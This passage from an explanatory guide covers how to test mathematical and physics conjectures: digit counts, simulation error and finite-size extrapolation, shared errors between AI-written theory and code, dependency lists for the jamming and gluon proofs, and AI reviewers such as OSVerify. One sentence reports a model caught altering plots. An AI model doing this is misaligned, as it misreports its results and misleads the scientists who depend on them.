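| Combinations of five constants with four-digit coefficients | about 10²⁰ | 25 |

If nobody recorded how many formulas were tried, counting the digits in the final formula gives a rough estimate. Each digit of a freely chosen whole number accounts for one matching digit, as does each choice from ten possible constants or functions. Only the remaining matching digits are evidence for the conjecture. The coefficients 13, 7 and 581 contain six digits, so the original six-digit match for self-avoiding walks left no digits as evidence. By 2012 the match had about five digits left over, but the conjecture was still false.

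Five or six matching digits beyond what the size of the search requires are too few for an important claim if more digits are available. Computing an ordinary integral to 100 digits usually takes seconds, so an evaluator can reasonably ask for at least 20 extra digits. These should come from a new computation done after the formula is fixed, preferably by a different method.

Some constants take too much computation for that. The largest calculation behind the 2016 value of μ used 2,400 processors of a supercomputer and still left the 15th digit uncertain. In such cases the evaluator should report how many digits agree and roughly how large the search was, then test another consequence of the formula, such as the singularities that the walk polynomial implied.

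A second kind of test is worth running even when many digits are available, because no number of extra digits would make the rule safe for the Borweins' series. The evaluator can examine a distant term, as with n = 1,000 above. If the formula contains a parameter, the evaluator can also change it and compare the two sides again, which may expose a near-equality that happens to be very close at one value.

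## Testing a conjecture by simulation

Some conjectures predict an average over random events, or a limit in an infinitely large system, that no exact method can compute. An evaluator has to test these by simulation, generating many random examples on a computer and measuring the quantity in each. The result has a random error because the sample is limited. It usually also has a finite-size effect, which is the difference between the quantity's value in a finite system and its value in the infinite limit.

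### Three conjectures about hopping spins

*Anomalous current fluctuations in the stochastic XNOR hopping model* (Pozsgay, 2026) contains three conjectures that need to be tested by simulation. Pozsgay, a physicist at Eötvös Loránd University, used ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 Sol extensively in the analysis, simulations and writing.

The model is a line of sites, each with a spin of +1 or −1. When the outer two of four neighbouring spins are equal and the inner two differ, the inner two swap at random times, at an average rate of one swap per unit of time. Each spin starts as +1 with probability (1 + m)/2, where m is the magnetization. The current J is the net number of +1 spins that have crossed a fixed point from left to right by time t. The conjectures concern the distribution of J when t is large.

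The derivation is based on pairs of equal neighbouring spins. A swap moves such a pair two sites along without changing its sign, and the pairs never overtake one another. J is the sum of the signs of the pairs that have crossed, with the sign reversed for pairs going left. Because the pairs block each other, the net number that cross grows only as t^(1/4). J grows at the same rate if the signs have a nonzero average, but only as t^(1/8) if m = 0, because the signs then mostly cancel.

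| Starting state | Scaled current | Conjectured limit | Mean square in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetization m everywhere, 0 < m < 1 | J/t^(1/4) | Normal distribution | σ² |
| m on the left, −m on the right | J/t^(1/4) | Half-normal (a normal distribution without the minus signs) | σ² |
| m = 0 everywhere | J/t^(1/8) | M-Wright (a normal distribution whose variance is itself random) | 0.2447 |

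$$\sigma^2=\frac{2m^2(1-m^2)}{(3+m^2)\sqrt{\pi}}$$

Earlier work had already suggested the powers of t and the last two shapes. The main new claims are the amplitudes, such as σ² = 0.0808 for m = 0.7, and these are the values to compare with simulation.

### The steps of a simulation test

1. Run the program on a case with a known answer.
2. Run it at several system sizes, and for several lengths of time if the conjecture is about long times.
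3. Estimate the random error of each result.
4. Extrapolate to the infinite limit.
5. Compare the limit with a prediction fixed beforehand, allowing for the errors from both sampling and extrapolation.

For the hopping model, a line of ten spins has only 1,024 states, so an evaluator could calculate the mean square of J exactly and check the program against it. A classical theorem also gives the spread of a marked particle that can't overtake the others. For the corresponding quantity at m = 0.7, the theorem implies 0.165 and Pozsgay's program gave 0.163. This is a useful check of the program, but it doesn't test how the program assigns signs to the pairs.

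### What three more digits cost

For n independent samples that vary with standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples, so three more digits take a million times as many. A processor that gets two digits in an hour would take 114 years to get five.

The formula underestimates the error if the samples aren't independent. Many programs make each configuration by changing the previous one, so successive measurements resemble each other. A common remedy is to average the measurements within long blocks and estimate the error from how much the block averages differ.

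The three-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, shows how much precision can matter. Nobody has an exact formula for the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. In 1986 Anders Rosengren conjectured one for the inverse temperature K:

$$\tanh K=(\sqrt5-2)\cos(\pi/8),\qquad K\approx0.2216586$$

A 1991 simulation gave 0.2216595 with an error of 0.0000026, in good agreement with Rosengren's conjectured value. In *Pushing the Limits of Monte Carlo Simulations for the 3d Ising Model*, Ferrenberg, Xu and Landau (2018) found 0.221654626 with an error of 0.000000005. Their estimate is about 800 standard errors from Rosengren's value. They used around 20 million processor-core hours. Their error was about 500 times smaller than the 1991 error, a reduction that would have taken about 270,000 times as many samples if nothing else had improved. They also repeat Michael Fisher's warning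 that other "exact conjectures" gave quite similar values.

### Extrapolating to an infinite system

A larger sample doesn't reduce the finite-size effect. In a system of size L, the measured quantity often behaves like

$$Q(L)\approx c+aL^{-\omega}$$

where c is the infinite limit and ω determines how fast the quantity approaches it. If ω is known, two sizes are enough to find c:

$$c=Q(2L)-\frac{Q(L)-Q(2L)}{2^{\omega}-1}$$

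Suppose a conjecture predicts c = 1, and simulations give 1.040 at L = 64 and 1.020 at L = 128, each with a standard error of 0.001.

| | ω = 1 | ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit c | 1.000 ± 0.002 | 0.972 ± 0.004 |
| Expected value at L = 256 | 1.010 | 1.006 |

The conjecture agrees perfectly with the estimated limit when ω = 1, but is off by nearly seven standard errors when ω = 0.5. Using the wrong ω gives a biased estimate with a small error bar, and taking more samples at the same two sizes would shrink the error bar without removing the bias.

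Measuring a third system size helps only modestly. The two expected values at L = 256 differ by 0.004, only about two standard errors once the uncertainty in all three measurements is included. Smaller systems separate the two cases more clearly, but further terms such as L^(−2ω) may also matter at those sizes.

If theory gives the correction exponent ω only within a range, an evaluator can vary ω across that range and see how far the extrapolated limit moves. In *Critical properties of the Antiferromagnetic RP2 model in three dimensions*, varying ω shifted some results by half their statistical error and left others unchanged. If theory doesn't give the form of the correction, extrapolation can easily understate the uncertainty, as *Efficient method of finding scaling exponents from finite-size Monte-Carlo simulations* (2013) warns. It recommends measuring several quantities that share the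 same limiting exponent but have different finite-size corrections, and fitting them together.

A false conjecture about percolation passed a simulation test whose precision was limited by finite-size effects, the errors that come from simulating a finite grid. In percolation, each link of a grid is present or absent at random. At the critical density of links, the length of the shortest route between two connected points a distance L apart grows as a power of L. In *Some geometric critical exponents for percolation and the random-cluster model*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2009) conjectured a formula for this exponent in a whole family of two-dimensional models. For percolation the formula gives 217/192, or 1.13021, and their simulations gave 1.1303 ± 0.0008. The simulations took about 66 years of processor time, and most of the error bar came from their own judgment of the size of the finite-size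 effects. In 2012 Deng and other colleagues measured 1.13077 ± 0.00002, which rules the formula out.

The earlier data gave a reason to doubt either the formula or the error bars. Apart from one case whose value was already known and built into the formula, they covered eight models, and all eight measurements were above the formula's predictions. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight being above would be 1 in 256. This didn't refute the formula, because finite-size effects can push every measurement the same way.

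### What the hopping simulations found

AI wrote the code for Pozsgay's simulations and the analysis scripts, and made the figures. Each main run used 10,000 or 20,000 independent random histories, and no parameter was adjusted to fit the data. The table gives the mean square of the scaled current at the latest time in each main run.

| Starting state | m | Time | Predicted limit | Measured | Difference |
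|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same m everywhere | 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.0651 | 0.0759 | +16.6% |
| | 0.7 | 16,384 | 0.0808 | 0.0837 | +3.6% |
| | 0.8 | 16,384 | 0.0714 | 0.0730 | +2.3% |
| m on the left, −m on the right | 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.0651 | 0.0761 | +16.8% |
| | 0.7 | 16,384 | 0.0808 | 0.0821 | +1.6% |
| | 0.8 | 16,384 | 0.0714 | 0.0711 | −0.5% |
| m = 0 everywhere | 0 | 65,536 | 0.2447 | 0.2410 | −1.5% |

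The simulations agree well with the prediction except at m = 0.5, where they differ from it by about nine standard errors. The prediction is for infinite time, though, and Pozsgay notes that the difference was shrinking but that the simulations can't rule out a lasting one.

The derivation gives a rough estimate of the difference. At m = 0.5, the net number of pairs that have crossed by time 16,384 averages only about three. With so few pairs, the randomness of their signs still matters, and by a rough calculation it adds about 0.008 to the mean square. That is most of the excess of 0.011, so the mismatch at m = 0.5 is weaker evidence against the conjecture than a gap of nine standard errors would normally be.

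This contribution shrinks only as t^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth requires 10,000 times as much simulated time. The line would also have to be about 100 times longer, because disturbances from its ends spread roughly as √t. Each history would therefore take about a million times as much computation. Deriving the correction properly and testing it at times the program can already reach would take far less work.

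The length of the line affected the results at m = 0. With the ends about 256 sites from the crossing point, the mean square at time 65,536 was 0.202, 17% below the prediction. With the ends twice as far away it was 0.241, and at four times the distance it was 0.242. The shortest line had agreed with the others up to time 16,384, so someone who had run only that one might have concluded that the conjecture failed at long times.

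Pozsgay also compared the whole distributions by measuring the area between the predicted and observed cumulative curves. This area fell at every successive time, but mostly because the possible values of J/t^(1/4) got closer together. J is a whole number, so these values are spaced t^(−1/4) apart. Even a perfect prediction, rounded to them, would leave an area of about a quarter of the spacing, or 0.022 at time 16,384. The measured areas at that time were between 0.022 and 0.032. The fall is therefore weaker support for the conjectured shapes than it appears, and the mean squares are a sharper test of the amplitudes.

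Pozsgay reports having carefully checked the physical arguments and derivations in this paper. A separate AI-generated manuscript contains a candidate proof, including the estimates needed to turn the approximations into theorems. The three statements remain conjectures because Pozsgay reviewed only the manuscript's overall structure and selected calculations, and reports not having the expertise for much of it.

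### Telling a failed conjecture from a failed method

A mismatch may come from the conjecture or from the program that tests it. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch*, give a formal rule for separating the two. Their system, SIMJECTURE, has AI agents test physical conjectures by simulation. A conjecture has four parts, H = (M, D, Q, P):

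- M is the physical model, meaning the equations and assumptions
- D is the set of situations in which the claim should hold
- Q is the quantity to measure
- P(x) is the predicted range of Q in situation x

The claim is that Q(x) lies in P(x) for every x in D. A simulation doesn't give Q(x) exactly, so the agents vary the grid, the time step and the method of measurement to find a range I(x) for it. If the numerical checks fail, they have to fix the program, and the conjecture stays open. Only when the program has passed do they compare the two ranges:

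| Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|
| I(x) lies entirely outside P(x) for some x | Falsified |
| I(x) lies entirely inside P(x) for every x tested | Supported within the tested scope |
| I(x) overlaps the edge of P(x), or the measured quantity mixes in other effects | Unresolved |

A trial study tested a conjecture about magnetic reconnection, in which magnetic field lines in a plasma break and rejoin, releasing energy. The conjecture was that the reconnection rate is proportional to a measure of the plasma's conductivity raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.45. When a finer simulation grid changed the rate more than expected, an AI reviewer blocked the comparison with the prediction and asked for an even finer grid. The final estimate of the power was −0.378, with a range from −0.431 to −0.325. This range lies entirely outside the predicted one, so the agents recorded the conjecture as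 falsified.

The main study took 136 hours and concerned a Z-pinch, a column of plasma that a large electric current squeezes with its own magnetic field. Z-pinches often radiate more energy than the inward motion of the plasma can supply. The starting conjecture was that magnetic reconnection directly accounts for at most 10% of the excess. In the simulation, all electrical heating came to 12.74% of the excess. The verdict was "unresolved" because this total includes heating from ordinary resistance as well as reconnection, so reconnection's share could be above or below 10%.

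The clearest result came from a different question. Spreading the outer plasma more widely delayed the main burst of radiation by 1.80 nanoseconds. At one point the wider plasma had radiated 153 joules less than the narrower one, but by 44 nanoseconds the totals agreed to within 0.08%. Before this run, Zhu and Wu expected a delay of about 2 to 3 nanoseconds followed by a recovery. The recovery occurred, but the delay was slightly shorter than they expected. If they had registered 2 to 3 nanoseconds as P, P would probably have been falsified under their own rule. The result is also about the simulated equations, which leave out the early stage when the metal wires turn into plasma.

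### When the theory and the code share an error

Agreement between a formula and a simulation is good evidence only if a mistake in one would have made them disagree. Suppose a model misreads the definition of the hopping process and uses half the correct swap rate in both the derivation and the code. Then σ² is too small by a factor of √2 in both, and the two results agree despite the error. This risk is greatest when one model writes the conjecture, the code and the analysis. Plotting can also create false agreement, and a supervising physicist has caught a model altering plots.

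In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misread a simulation task. They gave three models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source physics platform, and compared the equations in each program with an expert's version. Between 41% and 60% of the programs that ran solved a different problem. In a later test, where models also wrote down their understanding of the request, the figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. In a subset that Song and colleagues solved, 56 of 63 wrong programs gave results that were off by more than 1%.

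They then gave each model a list of differences between its code and its own written description of the task. This sometimes made the code worse, because the model changed correct code to match a mistaken description. That happened in 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's program got worse. A list based on the expert's description instead reduced the violations for every model tested. A consistency check therefore depends on a correct description from outside the model.

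A simulation can also inherit errors from the published theory it implements. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that implemented a model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped in a material. The source paper had left out a term for tritium released as defects in the material heal. The agent left it out too, so the program overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing caught the error, which automated checks alone had missed.

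### Automated checks of simulation code

*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysVEC, a system that automates several of these checks. One AI agent writes the program, and two others test and correct it.

| Check | What it does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and integration tests | Runs each function alone, then the whole program in stages | A program that runs but has the wrong physics |
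| Rubric test | Compares the code with an expert's list of requirements | Anything missing from the list |
| Physical assertion test | Tries small systems with exact answers, known symmetries and solved cases | Errors that have no effect in those cases |
| Convergence test | Increases the numerical effort until the result stops changing | A stable answer to the wrong problem |

One task was to reproduce a published graph of electrons held in a trap. The rubric test showed that the program used the wrong trap depth and left out a rescaling of the density. After the corrections, the program passed all six physical assertions. The agent then increased the number of optimization sweeps from 40 to 80, found that the energy had settled, and produced a graph almost identical to the published one.

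There is little evidence for the scientific checks. The full benchmark has 100 tasks from 21 articles, but computing costs limited these checks to five of them. The models were also old by late 2026 standards, with GPT-5.1 among the newest. Human experts still write the rubrics and assertions, which takes time but keeps the checks independent of the model's interpretation of the task.

### Writing a second program independently

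The most direct way to guard against a shared error is to have someone else write a second program from the definition, without seeing the derivation, the first program or the predicted value. A different AI model can do this, preferably from a definition that a person has checked. The evaluator then runs both programs on the same finite system, so the results can be compared without extrapolation and should agree within random error.

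AI has made it easier to write a second program to check the first. According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), the slow step appears to be shifting from writing code to verifying it. But if the two programs disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, Bamber and Wong (2026) had a small model write the same particle-detector simulation 50 times, and only 21 matched a reference.

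Agreement between AI-written programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their failures may not be independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 such programs for one specification on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate of 387 per million inputs, the vote would have failed less than once on average.

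The second program should therefore differ from the first in more than its code. *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations* (2026) presents new best-known arrangements of electric charges on a sphere, with a verification script that shares no code with the search. This protects against a bug in the search program, but Claude wrote both programs, so the same misunderstanding could still affect both.

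A second program for the hopping model could advance time in small steps instead of jumping from one swap to the next. It could also count the + spins on the right at the start and end instead of recording each crossing. If it too gave a mean square near 0.076 for m = 0.5 at time 16,384, a coding error would be much less likely to explain the excess.

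## Checking the argument behind a conjecture step by step

Numerical results and simulations can support a conjecture without explaining why it would be true. For example, two exponents in the theory of jamming added up to 1 to every digit physicists computed, but for twelve years nobody could explain why. An evaluator who wants the reason has to go through the supporting argument, and much of that work is finding out what each step depends on.

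### A dependency list for the jamming proof

Jamming occurs when disordered spheres are packed so tightly that they lock into a rigid arrangement. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues studied an idealized version in infinitely many dimensions and found three exponents: a = 0.29213…, b = 0.70787… and c = 0.41574…. They derived the relation b = (1 + c)/2, but had only numerical evidence that a + b = 1. In a different theory, Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had studied when a packing is mechanically stable. Their predictions agree with the 2014 theory if a + b = 1, which is further evidence for this equality.

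Parisi and Zamponi (2026) proved the relation with Claude's help in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. The proof uses two functions from the 2014 theory: p(t), which is positive because it comes from a probability, and f(t), which goes from 1 to 0. They define three integrals:

$$K=\int p\,f(1-f)\,dt,\qquad N=\int p\,f^2(1-f)\,dt,\qquad D=\int p\,(f')^2\,dt$$

Multiplying the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrating by parts cancels most of the terms and leaves

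$$c\,(D-2N)=(1-a-b)\,K$$

The 2014 theory also requires D = 2N, because the packing is at the edge of stability. The left side is therefore zero, so a + b = 1 as long as K is not zero.

A dependency list sets out the argument behind a conjecture and gives each step a status. A step is proved if the argument for it is written out, cited if it comes from earlier work, computed if someone has only checked it numerically or in particular cases, and assumed if nobody has given an argument for it.

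| Step | Claim | Status | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 2014 solution exists, is unique and has the expected form near jamming | Assumed, with numerical support | – |
| 2 | The equations for f and p, and b = (1 + c)/2 | Cited | 1 |
| 3 | D = 2N | Cited | 1 |
| 4 | c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K | Proved | 2 |
| 5 | K > 0 | Computed at first, now proved | 1, 2 |
| 6 | a + b = 1 | Computed in 2014, now proved from the steps above | 3, 4, 5 |

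An evaluator can find the unproved step that the conclusion depends on by removing each unproved step in turn and checking what still follows. This argument has only one, step 1. Without it, step 4 would still be a correct statement about any suitable solutions of the equations, but nothing would connect those solutions to packed spheres. Parisi and Zamponi list step 1 among their assumptions.

Step 5 is easy to overlook, but dividing by K is valid only if K is not zero. The equations have several solutions, and K is guaranteed to be positive only if f stays between 0 and 1. Numerical tests suggest that f does stay in this range. The proof follows f back to an earlier stage of the theory, where its values are all 0 or 1, and shows that it can't leave the range afterwards.

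Parisi and Zamponi used 40 prompts, most of them before they asked for a proof. They first had Claude study the equations numerically and write a program to test a + b = 1 to high precision. According to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, they had spent years looking for something more complicated, such as a hidden symmetry. They checked Claude's proof, pointed out inconsistencies that Claude corrected, and cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. They published the full conversation, so others can see where the model needed correcting.

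### What consistency checks can catch

Before reading a derivation closely, an evaluator can test its conclusion against conditions that any correct answer must meet. Each check catches only some errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A missing variable or a wrong power | √(h/g) for the time a ball takes to fall a height h, which should be √(2h/g) |
| Limits | Wrong behaviour at an extreme | The same formula, which correctly gives zero when h = 0 |
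| Known special cases | A wrong constant, or a pattern that fails early | 2^(n−1) for the most regions that chords between n points on a circle can make, which is right up to n = 5 but gives 32 instead of 31 at n = 6 |
| Symmetry | A formula that treats interchangeable objects differently | Zero, or any fixed multiple of the right answer |
| Recursion | A wrong step from n to n + 1 | A formula with the wrong starting value, if the evaluator checks only the step |
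| Two independent derivations | A slip in either one | An error in an assumption they share |

A recursion can establish more than the other checks, because a formula that has the right starting values and satisfies a correct recursion for every n is right for every n, by induction. Testing the recursion only for n up to 20 does not prove the formula for larger n.

### The gluon formula

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate how likely gluons are to interact in a given way. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its motion. The textbook result is that if exactly one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest level of approximation.

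In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument uses a convenient reference direction, but the calculation then divides by certain products of the gluons' momenta, so the argument fails if those products are all zero. In ordinary spacetime, real momenta can't meet this "half-collinear" condition without making the amplitude trivial, so the result applies to complex momenta or to a mathematical space with two time dimensions.

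The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons by hand. Apart from standard factors, each is a sum of products of plus and minus signs, with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms respectively. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter forms for a special region and proposed a formula for any number of gluons there:

$$A_{1\cdots n}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\left(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\right)$$

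Each gluon i has a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the pairs add up to (0, 0). The symbol sgᵢⱼ is the sign of yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ. The second term in the brackets is the sign calculated the same way from pair 1 and the sum of pairs 2 to m. Every bracket is −2, 0 or 2, so the amplitude is −1, 0 or 1.

An evaluator can compare this with the hand calculation for four gluons, which gives ½(sg₂₃sg₄₁ + sg₁₂sg₃₄):

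| Pairs for gluons 1 to 4 | Hand calculation | Proposed formula |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4), (1, 0), (1, 3), (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 0), (0, −2), (2, 1), (−4, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The formula is meant only for cases where a straight line through the origin separates pair 1 from all the others. No line does so in the second row, so that row doesn't refute the formula. An evaluator who had not recorded this condition would have reported a false counterexample.

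### How a wrong formula passes

Guevara and colleagues tested the amplitudes against five known identities. The amplitude must stay the same when the gluons' labels shift cyclically, and reversing their order must multiply it by (−1)ⁿ. Two identities, U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations, require certain sums of amplitudes over different orderings to be zero. The last, Weinberg's soft theorem, relates the amplitude for n gluons to the one for n − 1 as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

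A formula that gave zero for every n would pass all five tests, and so would one that gave twice the right answer. Each test is an identity that only relates amplitudes to one another, so it still holds if every amplitude is multiplied by the same number. The textbook answer is also zero, so the five identities alone could not have shown that the textbooks were wrong. The known amplitude for three gluons, which is 1 or −1, rules out both formulas.

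The main support for the formula before the proof was a pattern in four cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of GPT-5.2 then reasoned for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from a general recursion for these amplitudes and has three steps:

1. In the special region, a product that appears throughout the recursion is always zero.
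2. This removes all but one term of the recursion.
3. The remaining term is a product of factors that each equal s(1 + st)/2, where s and t are the two signs in a bracket of the formula. Since s² = 1, each factor is (s + t)/2, which gives the formula.

The first step is the hardest to follow. Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, reports not fully understanding it despite having done a doctorate on such amplitudes. The preprint attributes it to "a weighted-variance identity" without writing the identity out. Let gluons 2 to n have positive weights ωₖ = xₖ and slopes zₖ = yₖ/xₖ. Cut the list after gluon j, and let Ω and z̄ with a subscript be the total weight and average slope on the left or right of the cut. The identity is then

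$$\sum_{j=2}^{n-1}(z_{j+1}-z_j)\,\frac{\Omega_L\Omega_R}{\Omega_L+\Omega_R}\,(\bar z_R-\bar z_L)=\sum_{k=2}^{n}\omega_k(z_k-\bar z)^2$$

The right side is positive unless all the slopes are equal, so at least one term on the left must be positive. At the cut for that term, the two neighbouring gluons are in the same order as the averages on either side, so a factor of the product is zero. With slopes 0, 3 and 1 and equal weights of 1, both sides equal 14/3. Writing out one missing line like this can let any reader check a step they would otherwise have to take on trust.

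The physicists also confirmed by hand that the formula solves the recursion. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that they spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it and writing the paper. But the hand check and the proof both depend on the recursion, so neither can reveal an error in it.

The weakest entry on the dependency list is now probably the treatment of division by zero. Guevara and colleagues use the standard rule but mention that others have considered different ones for a space with two time dimensions. The choice matters because *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) includes a four-particle calculation in which the amplitude vanishes under a naive treatment. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) gives another argument for the textbook result of zero and notes the same half-collinear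 exception.

### Objections about novelty and guidance

*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls the result new but credits people with the central idea. It notes that earlier work by Edward Witten and others had already suggested where such amplitudes might be nonzero. It says that the physicists chose the problem and the half-collinear regime, and that the model recognized a pattern in expressions they had prepared.

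It is harder to establish how much guidance the model received because, as Krys notes, the team did not release the transcripts. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, based on an interview with Lupsasca, credits ChatGPT with finding the half-collinear regime. But a footnote describes that regime as one particle decaying into n − 1 others, which fits the narrower region where the formula holds, so the two accounts may be about different discoveries. Krys thinks the model helped find the narrower region.

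These objections concern credit and don't make the formula less likely to be true. Guidance does, however, reduce how much a second derivation adds to the evidence. The model that proved the formula ran in a fresh session, but Latent Space reports that its prompt included what the team had already learned. Its agreement with GPT-5.2 Pro is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had not communicated. The proof matters much more, because a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it.

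The team then had the model extend the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. According to Latent Space, the model took less than three days, and the physicists took three weeks to verify the results. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) includes a check that expands the five-particle amplitude into 44 terms and shows that in a special region they reduce to a product of three factors, as the general formula predicts.

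### Disclosing what nobody has checked

When an argument is too long for its author to check before releasing it, the best course is to say exactly which parts are unchecked, as Tianle Liu does in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026). Each step of Kac's walk changes an n-dimensional rotation by picking two coordinates at random and rotating them by a random angle. The problem is to find how many steps make the result nearly indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. In April 2026, Natesh Pillai and Aaron Smith showed that some multiple of n² log n steps is enough. Liu's paper presents a proof that a multiple of n² is necessary and sufficient.

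The proof came from about three days of work with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and about one more day of repairs and auditing. In the version of 29 August, Liu reports the state of the checking:

- **AI agents** kept the proof ledger, a running record of the argument, along with a map of its dependencies. They also searched for counterexamples to intermediate claims. Some claims turned out to be too strong, and Liu removed them.
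- **Programs** repeated finite algebraic calculations exactly, where the argument allowed it.
- **Claude Opus 5** audited the paper twice for a collaborator. Liu treats agreement between AI systems as a reason for further checking, which is sensible given how often AI reviewers miss errors.
- **Liu** reviewed the theorem, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions.
- **Nobody** had completed an independent line-by-line check of every long technical argument, so Liu calls the paper a preliminary proof report.

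The paper ends with a dependency audit that lists 11 stages, what each one uses and where to find it. The audit shows that the lower bound depends on none of the other stages. A rotation in n dimensions has N = n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and each step supplies one random angle, so fewer than N steps can reach only a set of zero volume. The upper bound depends on an estimate from another preprint that appeared the same month. If the rest of the argument failed, the lower bound would still stand, and the best upper bound would be whatever other work had established.

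This would be an even better example to follow if the audit listed who or what had checked each stage, so that a volunteer would know where to start. The verification statement could also include the discarded claims and their counterexamples, since another person or AI model might easily propose those claims again.

A ledger can also record the size of each error. Jiang (2026), in *Resolvent characteristics and quadratic mixing of Kac's walk on SO(n)*, proves an upper bound of order n² by a different route and lists the main estimates before the proofs. Two of them combine into a bound on how much a block of n(n − 1) steps shrinks the distance between two copies of the walk:

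$$\sqrt{2\eta}+C\,n^{-1/4}(\log en)^6\,\eta^{-10}$$

With η = n^(−1/100), the first term shrinks as n^(−1/200) and the second as n^(−3/20) times a power of a logarithm. So a reader can confirm within a minute that the estimates fit together, before deciding whether to believe each one.

No simulation could test this bound, which Jiang states as 2n^(−1/200), because it is below 1 only when n exceeds 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Jiang did not try to optimize the exponents, and the walk probably mixes well at ordinary sizes, but all the support for this estimate has to come from the argument. Jiang's proof uses different inputs from Liu's, so it supports the n² upper bound independently, but it can't repair any gap in Liu's proof.

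### Conditional results

An argument may show only that a conjecture C follows from a hypothesis H. C is then at least as likely as H, so an evaluator who gives H a 95% chance should give C at least 95%. A counterexample to C would also refute H. The jamming proof is conditional on step 1 of its dependency list, and Hooley's proof of Artin's corrected density is conditional on a generalized Riemann hypothesis. The record should state exactly which hypothesis the proof needs.

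When C implies a known hard problem Q, C is at most as likely to be true as Q. For example, a proof of Hardy and Littlewood's formula would also prove the twin prime conjecture. A short proof of such a claim used to be almost certainly wrong. Shortness is a weaker reason for doubt now that AI systems have solved several famous problems, but it is still reasonable to ask where the proof overcomes the known obstacle, such as the parity barrier for twin primes.

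Disproving a conjecture does not disprove the statements it implies. Mathematicians knew that the Mertens conjecture implied the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of it would have proved both. Its refutation ruled out this route to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven, but was not evidence against it.

A condition can sometimes be removed without settling the hypothesis. Gauss conjectured that the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields, which measure how far unique factorization fails in them, grow without limit. Erich Hecke proved this assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn completed a proof that assumed the hypothesis was false. One of the two assumptions must hold, so together the proofs establish the conjecture without showing whether the hypothesis is true.

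## Using AI reviewers and proof assistants

Checking a long argument line by line can take an expert weeks, so it makes sense to use software for the first pass. An AI reviewer, a language model asked to find errors in an argument, can read ordinary mathematical prose in minutes or hours, but it misses some errors and reports others that don't exist. A proof assistant is far more reliable, but someone must first write every definition and step in a formal language.

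### From a single prompt to OSVerify

The simplest AI reviewer is a model given a single prompt. To review the proofs proposed for OpenConjecture, Jenne and colleagues gave a model the conjecture, the paper it came from and the proposed proof, and asked for a verdict such as "verified proof", "invalid proof" or "disproved statement". They instructed the model to treat a proof of a weaker statement as invalid, but not to conclude from an invalid proof that the conjecture is false. They also told it not to answer "inconclusive" merely because a proof is difficult.

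A model that gives one overall verdict has to look for errors and judge their seriousness at the same time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe OSVerify, a system that separates these tasks:

1. One agent splits the proof into two parts and can split each part again.
2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always in view. For each error, it has to say which step fails and why that matters.
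3. A second agent takes one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times.
4. The proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes for any single error. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold.

The design assumes that a specific error is easier to confirm than to find. On research problems, the same model ranked a wrong proof as more suspect than a correct one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors instead, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time, although a stronger AI model labeled the errors for that comparison.

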